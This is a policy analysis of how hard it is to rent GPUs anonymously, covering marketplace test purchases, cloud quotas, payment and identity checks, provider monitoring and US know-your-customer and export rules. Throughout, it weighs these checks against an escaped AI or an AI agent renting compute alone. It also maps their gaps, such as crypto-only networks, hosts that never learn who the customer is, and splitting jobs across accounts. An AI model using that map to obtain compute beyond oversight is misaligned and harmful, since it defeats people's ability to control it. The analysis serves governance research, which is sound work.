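GPU.net advertised H100s at $2.15 an hour. Whenever the reviewers tried to book SXM H100s or H200s, the versions used in eight-GPU servers, the site returned an error. They eventually rented one H100 PCIe card and one machine with two L40S chips, and each started in about two minutes. The H100 was in a Montreal data center belonging to the cloud provider Hyperstack, and the L40S machine was in a Melbourne data center belonging to another provider, Sharon AI. GPU.net's total of 121,000 therefore includes machines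 that belong to other clouds, which may also list them.

The result on Akash was worse. In *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to rent one H200 and couldn't get it or an H100. They also tried an older AMD chip and two Nvidia gaming cards, the RTX 3080 and 4090, and gave up after waiting a few hours for a bid on the 4090. The network claimed 64 active providers.

A lack of hardware doesn't fully explain this. Overclock Labs put average use between December 2024 and November 2025 at 59% for the H100, 57% for the H200 and 56% for the 4090, so on an average day more than 40% of each type should have been idle. Use of the data-center chips peaked at about 95%, so the reviewers may have been unlucky with one or two types, but probably not with all of them at once. A buyer can rent an idle GPU only if its provider bids, and it seems more likely that something in the bidding failed or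 that the providers with idle machines weren't interested in such small jobs.

Nanos, Nishball and Patel had more success on other platforms. On Hyperbolic, an H100 started in under 25 seconds, the fastest they saw anywhere, but the connection kept dropping until they could no longer create or reach any machine (*Hyperbolic*). On Vast.ai, they got a working machine in Czechia and could only guess at its owner from its internet address (*Vast.ai*).

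Hydra Host is the main evidence that marketplaces can have more than leftover GPUs. According to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *Hydra Host*, it had run out of eight types of GPU, including the A100 and B200, but it listed full eight-GPU nodes of H100s in Vietnam and of H200s in India, Japan and Washington. Customers had to pay for a week in advance.

The reviewers could test little on some platforms. Aethir required buyers to fill out a form, and Nanos, Nishball and Patel write in *Aethir* that it isn't truly self-service. The reviewers had trouble opening an account at Clore, where the hosts are hobbyists and small cryptocurrency miners, according to *Clore* (Nanos, Nishball and Patel). Salad rents out mainly gaming cards, and even its "secure" tier had no SXM H100s, H200s or B200s (Nanos, Nishball and Patel, *Salad Cloud*).

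The reviewers wanted to judge quality, so they rented one or two machines per platform and didn't test how many they could rent. Someone who rented one H100 from GPU.net might have been able to get ten more, or none. The tests do show that an advertised total can differ greatly from what a newcomer can rent that day, and that a successful purchase can take minutes.

The tests are also more than a year old. *ClusterMAX 3.0*, from September 2026, deals mainly with managed clusters, so the 2025 purchases remain the most useful public test of these marketplaces. The newer evidence for Akash comes from the seller's side. On November 3, 2026, bids for an SXM H100 ranged from $2.04 to $3.16 per GPU-hour and averaged $2.73, according to Narahari. Akash Network weights that average by the number of GPUs each provider offers, and the website still showed the same figure on November 25. Providers were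 evidently bidding for H100 jobs by November 2026, which they hadn't done for the reviewers.

But a bid isn't a completed rental, and Narahari writes for Akash's own website. Listings also change. *NVIDIA H200 GPU Guide 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a listed H200 rate of $3.85 on October 22, but by November 25 the H200 was missing from the price table, and customers who wanted a B200 or B300 had to request access. A count of free H100s would be better evidence of what a buyer could rent than any of these prices, but such counts are rare. Fierce Electronics' *Akash is an Airbnb for GPUs* reported 49 H100 PCIe cards available on Akash in April 2024, which is too long ago to be much help now.

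### What scattered machines can run

GPU memory limits the size of the model a buyer can run. A model's parameters take two bytes each in the usual 16-bit format, or half a byte when compressed to four bits, which reduces quality somewhat. The table gives the largest model that would fit with a fifth of the memory left free for the text the model is working on.

| Hardware | Memory | Largest model, 2 bytes per parameter | Largest model, half a byte |
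|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 10 billion parameters | 38 billion |
| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 13 billion | 51 billion |
| One A100 or H100 | 80 GB | 32 billion | 128 billion |
| One H200 | 141 GB | 56 billion | 226 billion |
| Eight RTX 4090s in one machine | 192 GB | 77 billion | 307 billion |
| Eight H100s in one node | 640 GB | 256 billion | 1,000 billion |

These limits are approximate, since long inputs need more memory than short ones. Narahari's guides give similar sizes for the A100 but overstate what the H200 can hold. They list a 70-billion-parameter model as fitting on one H200 at two bytes per parameter, which would leave only one gigabyte for text. They also wrongly list Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama as fitting on two H200s at one byte per parameter. The model would take up 405 gigabytes, and two H200s hold 282.

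A full node, which the largest open models need, is much harder to find on these platforms than a single card, and combining cards in different places is a poor substitute. When a model runs across several GPUs, the GPUs must exchange results for every token. Inside a server with Nvidia's NVLink connections, each H200 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second. PCIe, the ordinary connection inside a computer, carries up to 128 gigabytes per second. A one-gigabit internet line carries 0.125, which is 7,200 times slower than NVLink.

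Giving each machine a block of consecutive layers can reduce the traffic, because only intermediate results have to pass between machines, but the delay remains. If a token has to pass through four machines that are 30 milliseconds apart, the network alone adds about 0.12 seconds per token, which limits each agent to roughly eight tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' test of agents required about 30 tokens per second. Many slow agents could share such a chain, so its total output might still be useful.

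Unreliable hosts also cause far more lost working time when a model is split across them than when each runs its own copy. Suppose each host is online 95% of the time and fails independently of the others. A model that needs ten hosts at once would run about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), while ten separate copies, one per host, would lose 5% of their total working time on average. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) found a similar pattern among professional clouds. Using a top-rated provider instead of a middling one cut the total cost of large training jobs by 5–15%, but made almost no difference when each node served its own copy, because software can send a failed node's requests to another.

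Home computers are likely to go offline more often than machines in a data center. They may also become more common as hosts, since Akash opened sign-ups in early 2026 for Homenode, a program that lets owners of RTX 4090s, 5090s and some workstation cards rent them out from home. When a host goes offline, the customer loses any work saved only on that machine and has to load the model onto another. A 70-billion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter is 35 gigabytes, which takes about five minutes to download over a one-gigabit line. Kimi K2.6 is 500 gigabytes and takes over an hour, and the customer first has to find another free node that can hold it.

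## What providers ask of a new customer: quotas, payment and identity

A buyer who finds an available machine still needs the seller's permission to rent it. Sellers mostly limit how much hardware a first-time customer can use and try to get paid early. Many also collect a name and payment details, mainly to protect their income, but this may not establish who is really renting.

### Default quotas at Amazon, Google and Microsoft

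A new Amazon Web Services (AWS) account can't rent any GPUs on demand until AWS raises its quota. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists the default quotas as of August 2026. Each family of machines has a separate quota in each region, measured in virtual processors (vCPUs), which are shares of a machine's ordinary processors. The default is zero for the P family (machines with H100 and newer chips), the G family (machines with smaller GPUs) and machines with Amazon's own AI chips. A new account starts with five vCPUs, all for ordinary machines without GPUs.

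These figures are from the edition for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate service. But AWS Fundamentals, an independent website, reproduces AWS's general list with the same zeros, and the spot quotas for P and G machines are zero there too. AWS can raise 224 of the 230 quotas on the list. Until it raises a quota, a request for a machine above that quota fails, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*.

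Google sets its quotas in numbers of GPUs. A customer needs one quota for the chosen GPU model in the chosen region and another for GPUs of all types in all regions, according to Google Cloud, which lists no standard default and notes that quotas differ between projects. Customers have reported starting at zero. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer with a total quota of zero wanted one small GPU to train a Korean speech model.

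Google has no standard on-demand quota for the H200, B200, GB200 or GB300. Its quotas for those chips cover only spot machines and machines under a longer commitment. So the H100 is the most powerful Nvidia chip for which a Google customer can request a standard on-demand quota.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, also has a default quota of zero cores for dedicated GPU machines, according to the China edition of *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning*. Azure Machine Learning has a separate default of 100 to 3,000 cores for low-priority machines, which Microsoft can take back. That quota covers all machine types together, so it doesn't show that a new customer can get GPUs.

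Azure also limits the total number of cores an account can use in a region. Microsoft's *Quota operations guide* gives a default of 20 for pay-as-you-go customers and 350 for companies with an enterprise agreement. A machine has to fit within both the regional total and the quota for its family.

Free trials don't help a new customer get GPU capacity. Google's trial comes with $300 of credit, but trial users can't add GPUs or request a higher quota, according to Google Cloud. Microsoft doesn't raise quotas for free trials either.

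### Converting virtual processors into GPUs

AWS's machine names make it fairly easy to work out how much quota a machine needs. A machine whose name ends in "xlarge" has four vCPUs, multiplied by any number before "xlarge", so a p5.48xlarge has 48 × 4 = 192 vCPUs, along with eight H100s. A customer who wants one such node needs a P quota of 192, but the default is zero. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* gives a smaller example, in which a G quota of eight vCPUs is enough for two g4dn.xlarge machines with one GPU each, and a third requires a quota of 12.

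The defaults used to be much higher. Cloudsoft's *AWS EC2 On-Demand Instance Limits*, written when AWS was introducing vCPU quotas, gives documented defaults of 128 vCPUs each for the P and G families. The table shows how many GPUs those quotas would allow on machines AWS rents out today.

| Machine | GPUs per machine | vCPUs per machine | Machines within 128 vCPUs | Total GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
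| g4dn.xlarge | 1 T4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| p5.4xlarge | 1 H100 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| p4d.24xlarge | 8 A100s | 96 | 1 | 8 |
| p5.48xlarge | 8 H100s | 192 | 0 | 0 |

The same quota would therefore allow eight separate H100s but not the eight in one server that the largest open models need. Estimating GPU capacity from a vCPU quota requires knowing the machine type.

Azure also limits the total number of vCPUs a customer can use in each region. The default limit for pay-as-you-go customers is 20, and Azure's smallest A100 machine has 24 vCPUs, so a customer with the default limit couldn't start one even after Microsoft had raised their A100 quota.

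### How a customer gets a higher quota

AWS raises on-demand quotas automatically as a customer's usage grows, and customers can also request an increase through the AWS website. An account with a GPU quota of zero has no GPU usage, so its first increase almost certainly requires a request. AWS doesn't give a standard waiting time in its description of the process.

According to Google Cloud, automated systems judged most requests for more quota as of September 2026, using criteria that include how much hardware is available and how long the customer has used the service. Google keeps the full criteria secret, partly to stop people from manipulating the process. Some requests go to human reviewers, who can consider a customer's circumstances. Google may also ask for payment in advance, which it credits to the account. It also limits how many projects a customer can create. Google Cloud's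 *How to request more project quota* lists previous usage and past penalties for abuse among the factors Google considers when a customer asks to create more.

Microsoft says it usually answers requests for spot quota within a few minutes, and customers it turns down can take the request to a support engineer. But it also blocks some types of subscription from using certain machines in certain regions, whatever their quota. Its engineers manually review requests to lift those restrictions, and the *Quota operations guide* says approval times are not guaranteed.

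For some quota increases, Microsoft also asks what the customer plans to do. A customer who wants to run more models as online services on Azure Machine Learning has to describe the workload, the expected traffic, the number and type of machines, and whether the budget covers them. These questions might deter a careless fraudster, but the answers all come from the customer, and even plausible ones don't prove the customer's identity.

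Customer complaints show how strict the process can be. Google's system automatically rejected one customer's request for a single GPU to train a speech model, although the customer had active billing and expected to use only 50 to 100 GPU-hours a month, worth about $35 to $140. In *Cloud Run GPU Quota Not Activated After 50+ Hours on Paid Account* (2026), a customer who had moved from a free trial to a paid account in January still had a GPU quota of zero more than two days later. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, Google automatically refused a user named miend, who had a long billing history. Its sales staff then said they couldn't help because the project was personal and not part of an organization.

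The most informative complaint, *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey*, comes from a customer who had a paid account and had gone through identity verification but still couldn't get one T4, an old and fairly weak GPU. Verification evidently doesn't guarantee a quota. But the complaints don't show how often Google refuses people, since customers who get their GPUs have little reason to post about it. A new buyer might get an answer in minutes, wait for days or never get a GPU, and no public figures show how common each outcome is.

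### Reserving a block of machines

AWS also lets customers book GPUs for a fixed period through Capacity Blocks. As of September 2026, a block can have up to 64 machines, and an organization can reserve up to 256 for any one date across all its accounts, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. With eight GPUs per machine, those limits are 512 and 2,048 GPUs. Not every machine type comes in blocks of 64 in every region. Some blocks can start within 30 minutes, and customers can book others up to eight weeks ahead.

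AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML expands to P4d instances* (2024) listed a 14-day maximum for these reservations. They can now last one to 14 days or any whole number of weeks up to 26, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, and AWS (2026) confirmed the six-month maximum in June. An approved customer can therefore use a website to buy time on a cluster that would require a negotiated contract elsewhere.

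Machines in a block don't count against the on-demand quota, but they have their own quota. Classmethod's *キャパシティブロック予約を利用して P5 系 インスタンスを起動する際に、考慮する制限値を教えてください* (2024), a support article from a Japanese cloud consultancy, explains that AWS limits the vCPUs in blocks active at the same time, both per account and per organization. Both limits default to zero in the AWS Fundamentals list, so a new account can't order a block of any size without a quota increase. The maximum block of 64 p5.48xlarge machines, or 512 GPUs, would need a quota of 12,288 vCPUs.

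Payment is the other obstacle. AWS charges the full price when the customer books, and it releases the block if it can't collect the money within 12 hours or by five minutes before the start, whichever comes first, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*. Customers can't cancel. In January 2026, AWS raised the hourly rate for one type of eight-GPU machine from $34.61 to $39.80, InfoQ (2026) reported. At that rate, one machine costs about $955 a day and a full block of 64 costs about $61,000. Two weeks of the full block would cost about $856,000, and 256 machines for the maximum 26 weeks would cost about $44.5 million. AWS raised its prices again later in 2026, according to the Miami Herald (2026), so these figures are now too low.

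Microsoft lets Azure customers reserve particular machines and pay as they go, including for time when the machines sit unused. Google counts a reservation against a customer's GPU quota, just as it does a running machine, so a reservation can't give the customer more GPUs than the quota allows.

### Neoclouds

Neoclouds vary more than hyperscalers. Some let customers rent a few GPUs through a website, while others prefer to sell whole clusters through sales staff, who can identify the customer before offering any hardware.

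The order size at which a buyer must go through a sales team instead of self-service varies. Heim and Egan reported that buyers usually negotiated orders of 512 chips in 2023. In early 2026, some of the largest neoclouds would no longer rent out even a single node. The threshold probably falls when hardware is scarce, because a seller with large customers waiting has little reason to serve small ones.

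Advance payment matters more to a small cloud than to Amazon. At October's median advertised rate of $3.53 per H100 per hour, an eight-GPU node costs about $4,700 a week and $20,000 a month. A provider that bills at the end of the month in effect lends a new customer $20,000. If the customer pays each week in advance, the provider lends nothing and has much less reason to check whether the customer can pay.

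A seller learns more about a customer who signs a contract, because it has to know whom it could sue. It will usually want a company's legal name and some evidence that the company can pay. These checks would expose an individual using an invented name, but not the owners of a shell company.

### Marketplaces and peer-to-peer networks

If a customer pays a marketplace with a stolen card, the bank may reverse the payment after the rental has ended, when the marketplace may already have paid the host. Requiring a prepaid balance prevents unpaid bills but not such reversals, so platforms that take cards still have a reason to watch for suspicious cards.

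Some self-service platforms cap an account's hourly spending rather than its number of GPUs, so the number it can rent depends on the price. A hypothetical limit of $100 an hour would allow 28 H100s at $3.53 each, or 50 at the $1.99 that Runpod charged for its cheapest H100s in September. When a shortage raises prices, the same limit allows fewer GPUs.

A buyer's bank can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment, so a seller that accepts only cryptocurrency has the least commercial reason to ask for a name. It may still screen buyers, as Aethir did with its form.

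Marketplaces also split information about a customer between the platform and the host. The platform handles the payment, while the host has the machine and may never learn who is using it. For example, Hyperstack supplied the H100 that reviewers rented through GPU.net, but it may have known only that GPU.net was its customer.

| Type of sale | What limits a first purchase | Payment | What the seller learns about identity |
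|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler, on demand | GPU quota, generally zero until the provider approves more | Usually after use, sometimes in advance for a higher quota | Name, address and payment details, with further checks on some customers |
| Hyperscaler, reserved block at Amazon | Separate quota, zero by default | All in advance | The same as for on-demand rental |
| Neocloud, self-service | Free machines and the provider's account limits | Card or advance payment | Varies, often little beyond contact and payment details |
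| Neocloud, contract | Negotiation with sales staff | Negotiated, often with some money in advance | Usually a company's legal name and evidence that it can pay |
| Marketplace | Free machines, the customer's balance and sometimes an hourly spending limit | To the platform, often in advance | Varies, and the host may learn nothing |
| Peer-to-peer network | Providers' willingness to take the job and the customer's balance | Usually cryptocurrency | Often no verified name, unless the operator adds its own check |

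The lower rows summarize practices that vary by company, so they describe any particular seller less reliably than the hyperscaler rows do.

### Why sellers set these limits

Microsoft says it sets quotas to prevent budget overruns caused by fraud and to stay within its capacity. It describes a quota as "a credit limit on Azure resources, not a capacity guarantee". A cloud that bills after use starts a new customer with a low limit and raises it as the customer pays. Google emphasizes fairness between customers and handling sudden spikes in demand.

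Cryptocurrency mining makes GPUs especially attractive to thieves, because it turns computing time directly into money. Someone who mines on another person's account pays for neither the hardware nor the electricity, so even very inefficient mining makes a profit. Google prohibits mining during its free trial, and Cloudsoft recommends low limits in case someone takes over an account. A thief can't run up a GPU bill on an account with a GPU quota of zero, but if the quota allows 64 eight-GPU machines, the bill could reach $61,000 a day at AWS's January block rate.

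These motives explain why a cloud might refuse a student one old GPU while renting hundreds of new ones to a company through the same website. Neither decision depends much on what the customer will run. The student's business is worth perhaps $100 a month, which hardly pays for a human review, and a new account with little history looks much like a fraudster's. An established company has a record of paying its bills.

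Quotas are an uneven safeguard against AI misuse. They are an obstacle to an AI agent or a person who opens a new account and wants a node the same day. They do much less to stop a customer with a good payment record, and they don't verify that the person using an established account is its owner. Recorded fraud cases show that this gap matters in practice.

Google's trial is an example of a voluntary identity check. A new user must provide a card or another payment method, and in some countries may also have to verify a bank account. Google places a temporary hold of up to a dollar on the card and uses the payment information to verify identity and reduce fraud. It also keeps a profile with a name, an address and, where the law requires it, a tax number. This is considerably more than an email address, but a working card mainly shows that the user can pay. The law determines whether cloud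 companies must establish their customers' identities, as banks must.

### What a provider can see after sign-up

A provider can keep learning about a customer after the first rental. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that governments make use of this, much as they already require banks and airlines to keep records and verify identities. A provider could secure the systems it hosts, keep records, verify what customers say about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. Enforcement could include, for example, disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

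At a minimum, providers already know what they bill and have basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues argue that this is probably enough to estimate how much computing a job has used and to tell whether it is large-scale training or inference (running a finished model). The provider would not have to read the customer's code or data.

This is most plausible for a large training run, in which thousands of chips work at close to full load for weeks and constantly exchange results. Few other jobs look like that. The total computation is also simple to calculate from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran.

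The same two facts are much less informative about a small anonymous renter. A node of eight H100s running for a 30-day month uses 5,760 GPU-hours. A training run at the 10^26-operation threshold takes about 69 million GPU-hours, or 12,000 times as many. Even 1,000 H100s would reach only about 1% of the threshold in a month. A monitoring system built to find frontier training would therefore flag almost none of the customers discussed here, which is appropriate because the paper is about workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

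Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a node running copies of an escaped model and a node answering questions for an online shop are both doing inference. The provider might see that both are busy around the clock and use similar amounts of power, but they differ in the text going in and out, which the provider has agreed not to read. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that, without direct access to a customer's code and data, providers can't currently verify details such as the training data or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

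They suggest that confidential computing could eventually help. It runs a program in a sealed part of the hardware and can produce evidence of what ran there, so a customer could prove something about a job without revealing the rest. But it works only with customers who want to prove something, and it is usually used to hide data from the company that owns the machine. They also say that more work is needed to make workload classification robust to evasion.

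The record-keeping they described now largely exists, because providers need it for billing and support. AWS's invoices match each advance payment to a reservation, and its bills separate used hours from unused ones. AWS customers can also keep a log of requests concerning their blocks. Google's quota system monitors each customer's consumption. After an incident, records like these could show which account had rented a machine, when, and how it had paid, but they would identify a person only if the account details were genuine.

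There is much less public evidence that anyone has built the classification and verification parts. The three companies' quota and billing documents from 2026 describe automatic limits, payment checks and usage records, but no system that sorts AI workloads by type for safety purposes. The companies may have such a system without disclosing it, just as Google does not disclose its quota criteria. Official support for the idea has also weakened in the United States, where President Trump in January 2025 revoked the 2023 executive order that was the paper's main case study.

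Monitoring is probably more useful against small renters when somebody complains. If a victim reports an attack from an internet address, the provider can look up the account and stop the machine without having classified anything beforehand. This works best when one company owns the hardware, takes the payment and answers complaints. On a marketplace, the host may have to ask the platform who the customer was, and the customer can keep using other hosts' machines until the platform closes the account.

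## What the law requires sellers to know about their customers

US law doesn't generally require a cloud company to find out who its customers are. Sanctions law comes closest. American companies may not do business with anyone on the Treasury Department's sanctions lists, and the Treasury can fine a seller even if it breaks this rule unknowingly. Many sellers therefore check customers' names against the lists, but this catches a sanctioned person only if they give their real name.

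In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, but it appears never to have issued a final rule. It brought a different rule into force on November 19, 2026, which concerns companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. That rule applies only to amounts of computing power that would cost thousands of dollars an hour to rent.

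### The identity checks proposed in 2024

The Commerce Department's proposal combines requirements from two executive orders. President Trump signed the first on January 19, 2021, and it was about hacking, not AI. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could establish who had paid. Trump told the department to make US providers verify who their foreign customers were. President Biden's 2023 order on AI then called for similar checks by foreign resellers of US cloud services, and for reports when foreign customers trained large models.

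The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", or rented computing on which customers run software they choose. It set no minimum size, so it applied to a web server that costs a few dollars a month as well as to GPUs. Each provider would have needed a written program for identifying customers. The provider would have had to collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed and certify their programs to Commerce every year.

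The proposal would have required full verification only for foreign customers. But a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, and Commerce let providers choose methods to suit their own risks. One provider might have asked everyone for a passport or driver's license, while another might have accepted an American billing address. The proposal would have made it harder to rent without giving any details, but its effect on buyers with false or borrowed American identities would have depended on each provider's methods.

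A US provider would also have had to make sure that its foreign resellers ran identification programs that met the same standard, and stop supplying any that didn't. This mattered because the last seller in a chain is often the only one that deals with the user. Commerce could have exempted providers that ran a good enough program for detecting and deterring abuse, so some large clouds might have avoided the identity requirements altogether.

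The part about AI would have required a provider to report to Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was paying to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations for such models, far more than an unvetted buyer could plausibly rent, so the identity checks would have mattered more to small renters than the reporting requirement.

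Commerce accepted comments until the end of April 2024. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the training reports and for much of the reseller section. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce was still instructed to write the identity rule. Nearly three years after the proposal, there is no sign that Commerce has finished the rule, and providers don't have to follow a proposed one.

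### Checks above a threshold, and the objections

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed a narrower plan in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. It would apply only to customers who used more than a certain amount of computing power. The government would work with industry to set this threshold high enough to spare developers who weren't working on frontier models, and would revise it as the technology changed. Providers would verify customers above the threshold, keep records on them and report high-risk customers to the government.

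They argued that controlling rental is more precise than controlling chip exports. An export ban denies chips to harmless and dangerous buyers alike, and once a chip has left the country it is hard to get back. A cloud provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut the customer off at any time.

If the worry is an escaped AI or a criminal running an existing model, the biggest problem is that running a model takes far less hardware than training one. The table compares three amounts of hardware, with costs based on October's median advertised rate of $3.53 per H100-hour. The number of agents is based on Nvidia's figure of 1.4 agents per H200 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

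| Hardware | Cost per hour | Time to perform 10^26 operations | Agents, if the chips are H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s (one node) | $28 | about 1,000 years | 11 |
| 758 H100s (the threshold in the November 2026 rule) | $2,676 | about 10 years | 1,060 |
| 48,000 H100s | $169,000 | 60 days | 67,000 |

A scheme that starts at frontier training would therefore miss an operation with thousands of agents. Egan and Heim designed their scheme to oversee frontier development and acknowledged that it wouldn't deal with every risk from AI. The government could lower the threshold to a single node, but the scheme would then also cover university groups, start-ups and many hobbyists, whom the threshold was meant to exempt. A single-node threshold would still miss smaller models that run on one GPU.

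A threshold also has to apply to each customer rather than each account, because ten accounts with one node each are as useful for running copies of a model as one account with ten nodes. A provider that doesn't know who its customers are can't reliably add up what each one rents, and no provider can see what a customer rents from others. So a low threshold requires at least a light identity check of every customer, which brings the plan closer to Commerce's.

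Privacy is a stronger objection to Commerce's version than to Egan and Heim's. The 2024 proposal would have treated both hosting for a dissident's blog and a cluster of H100s as infrastructure as a service, so companies would have had to store identifying details about people who posed no particular risk. Those records can leak, and governments can demand them. A scheme limited to GPUs in data centers would affect far fewer people, most of whom already give their provider a name and a payment card. Some would still lose privacy they value, such as a researcher who doesn't want a competitor or a government to know what they are working on.

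The cost to small sellers depends on the kind of check. Stripe, a payments company, has charged $1.50 to check an identity document against a selfie, which is little next to the $28 an hour for a node. Finding out who owns a foreign company takes far longer and may need a specialist. The fixed costs of a written program, staff training and annual certification are also a bigger burden for a cloud with 50 customers than for Amazon. A hobbyist who rents out a gaming PC through a marketplace could arguably have counted as a provider under the 2024 proposal. Putting the duty to check customers on the platform would make more sense, since it already takes the payment, but some peer-to-peer networks have no company that could do the checks.

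Customers who dislike the checks, or can't pass them, could also move to foreign sellers, so Egan and Heim wanted the US to bring other countries into the scheme. The problem is serious for small rentals, because a node in Vietnam or Iceland runs a model as well as one in Virginia. The US has some leverage over foreign sellers, because nearly all of them rent out chips that are subject to US export rules. The Commerce Department used that leverage in November 2026, though for a different purpose.

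Node-level identity checks would probably stop buyers who can't or won't present any identity, including an AI system with no human helper. They would be less effective against someone using a stolen identity or a willing person's name. The case for mandatory KYC is therefore much stronger if a government mainly wants to stop AI systems acting alone than if it mainly wants to stop organized crime.

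### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

For years, Chinese companies could rent advanced Nvidia chips that they couldn't legally buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a 2009 opinion from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. The bureau concluded that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't an export, and it reaffirmed that opinion in 2014.

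The new rule narrows that exception. It still regulates the movement of chips, but whether a shipment needs a license now depends on who will use the chips remotely. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Group D:5 is the US list of more than 20 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The bureau decides on applications case by case.

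Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of where the data center is. A data center in Norway falls under the rule if it rents enough GPUs to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, but not if it rents the same GPUs to a Norwegian company. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) incorrectly describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in embargoed countries.

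Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert by another law firm, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by spreading one customer's machines over several linked sites. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

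The license requirement also covers changes in who uses the chips after export. If a data center bought its chips for European customers and then starts renting a significant volume to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. The requirement still applies if the chips are in a foreign-made server, because the exemption that export rules often give foreign products with little American content isn't available here.

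Data centers that were already providing such services before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", which presumably would make it harder to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements significant but contestable, so they may be disputed.

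The bureau exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses products for an online shop or posts for a social network, because it doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. Without access to a customer's code and data, a seller can't easily confirm that the customer is using the exemption honestly.

The rule also requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an above-average risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Commerce issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting mainly on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

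### How many GPUs the threshold allows

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 H100s, or about 95 nodes of eight, exceed it. The table gives the same calculation for other chips, using Nvidia's published speeds.

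| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 201 |

The limit allows a similar amount of raw computation whichever chip the customer rents, but the number of agents the chips can run varies widely. At Nvidia's rates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 757 H200s could run about 1,060 agents, while 200 GB300s could run 11,500, though tuning may explain part of the gap. TPP, like the H100-equivalent, leaves out memory and the links between chips, so the threshold is a poor limit on running models. The bureau says it wants to restrict both training and running models.

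TPP measures speed, and the threshold doesn't limit how long a customer can rent the chips. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year, stay below the threshold, and perform about 9 × 10^24 operations, assuming the 40% efficiency that Heim and Egan used. That is enough for a substantial training run, though only 9% of the 10^26-operation threshold in Biden's order.

It's less clear whether the bureau applies the 12,000,000 threshold to each Chinese company separately or to all of a data center's Chinese customers combined. Its own description refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" in the plural. Ten companies with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold combined, but none would come close separately. A combined threshold would give sellers far more reason to look into their small customers.

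### What sellers have to check

The bureau writes that data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. If a customer registered in Singapore belongs to a Cayman Islands company that in turn belongs to one in Shanghai, the seller has to trace the ownership all the way to Shanghai.

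The summary of the rule doesn't list documents that a seller must collect, but the bureau's May 2025 guidance gives some idea of what the bureau expects. In it, the bureau recommended that sellers of advanced chips look at when a customer was incorporated and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, because buyers who want to get around export controls often use new companies.

US export law defines "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer it when a seller deliberately ignores evidence. A data center that rents 1,000 H100s to a month-old company with no website and a Chinese director can't safely defend itself by saying it never asked. But if a customer hides its owners well and nothing looks suspicious, the seller may not have had "knowledge".

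The rule changes little for most small rentals. A provider with fewer than 758 H100s can't exceed the threshold unless it is part of a larger group of linked data centers. A bigger provider will sensibly start with its largest customers, because they could take it over the threshold. Those customers mostly rent under negotiated contracts and have already identified themselves to the seller, truthfully or not. A person who rents one node by card accounts for about 1% of the threshold, and the seller has little legal reason to ask for more information.

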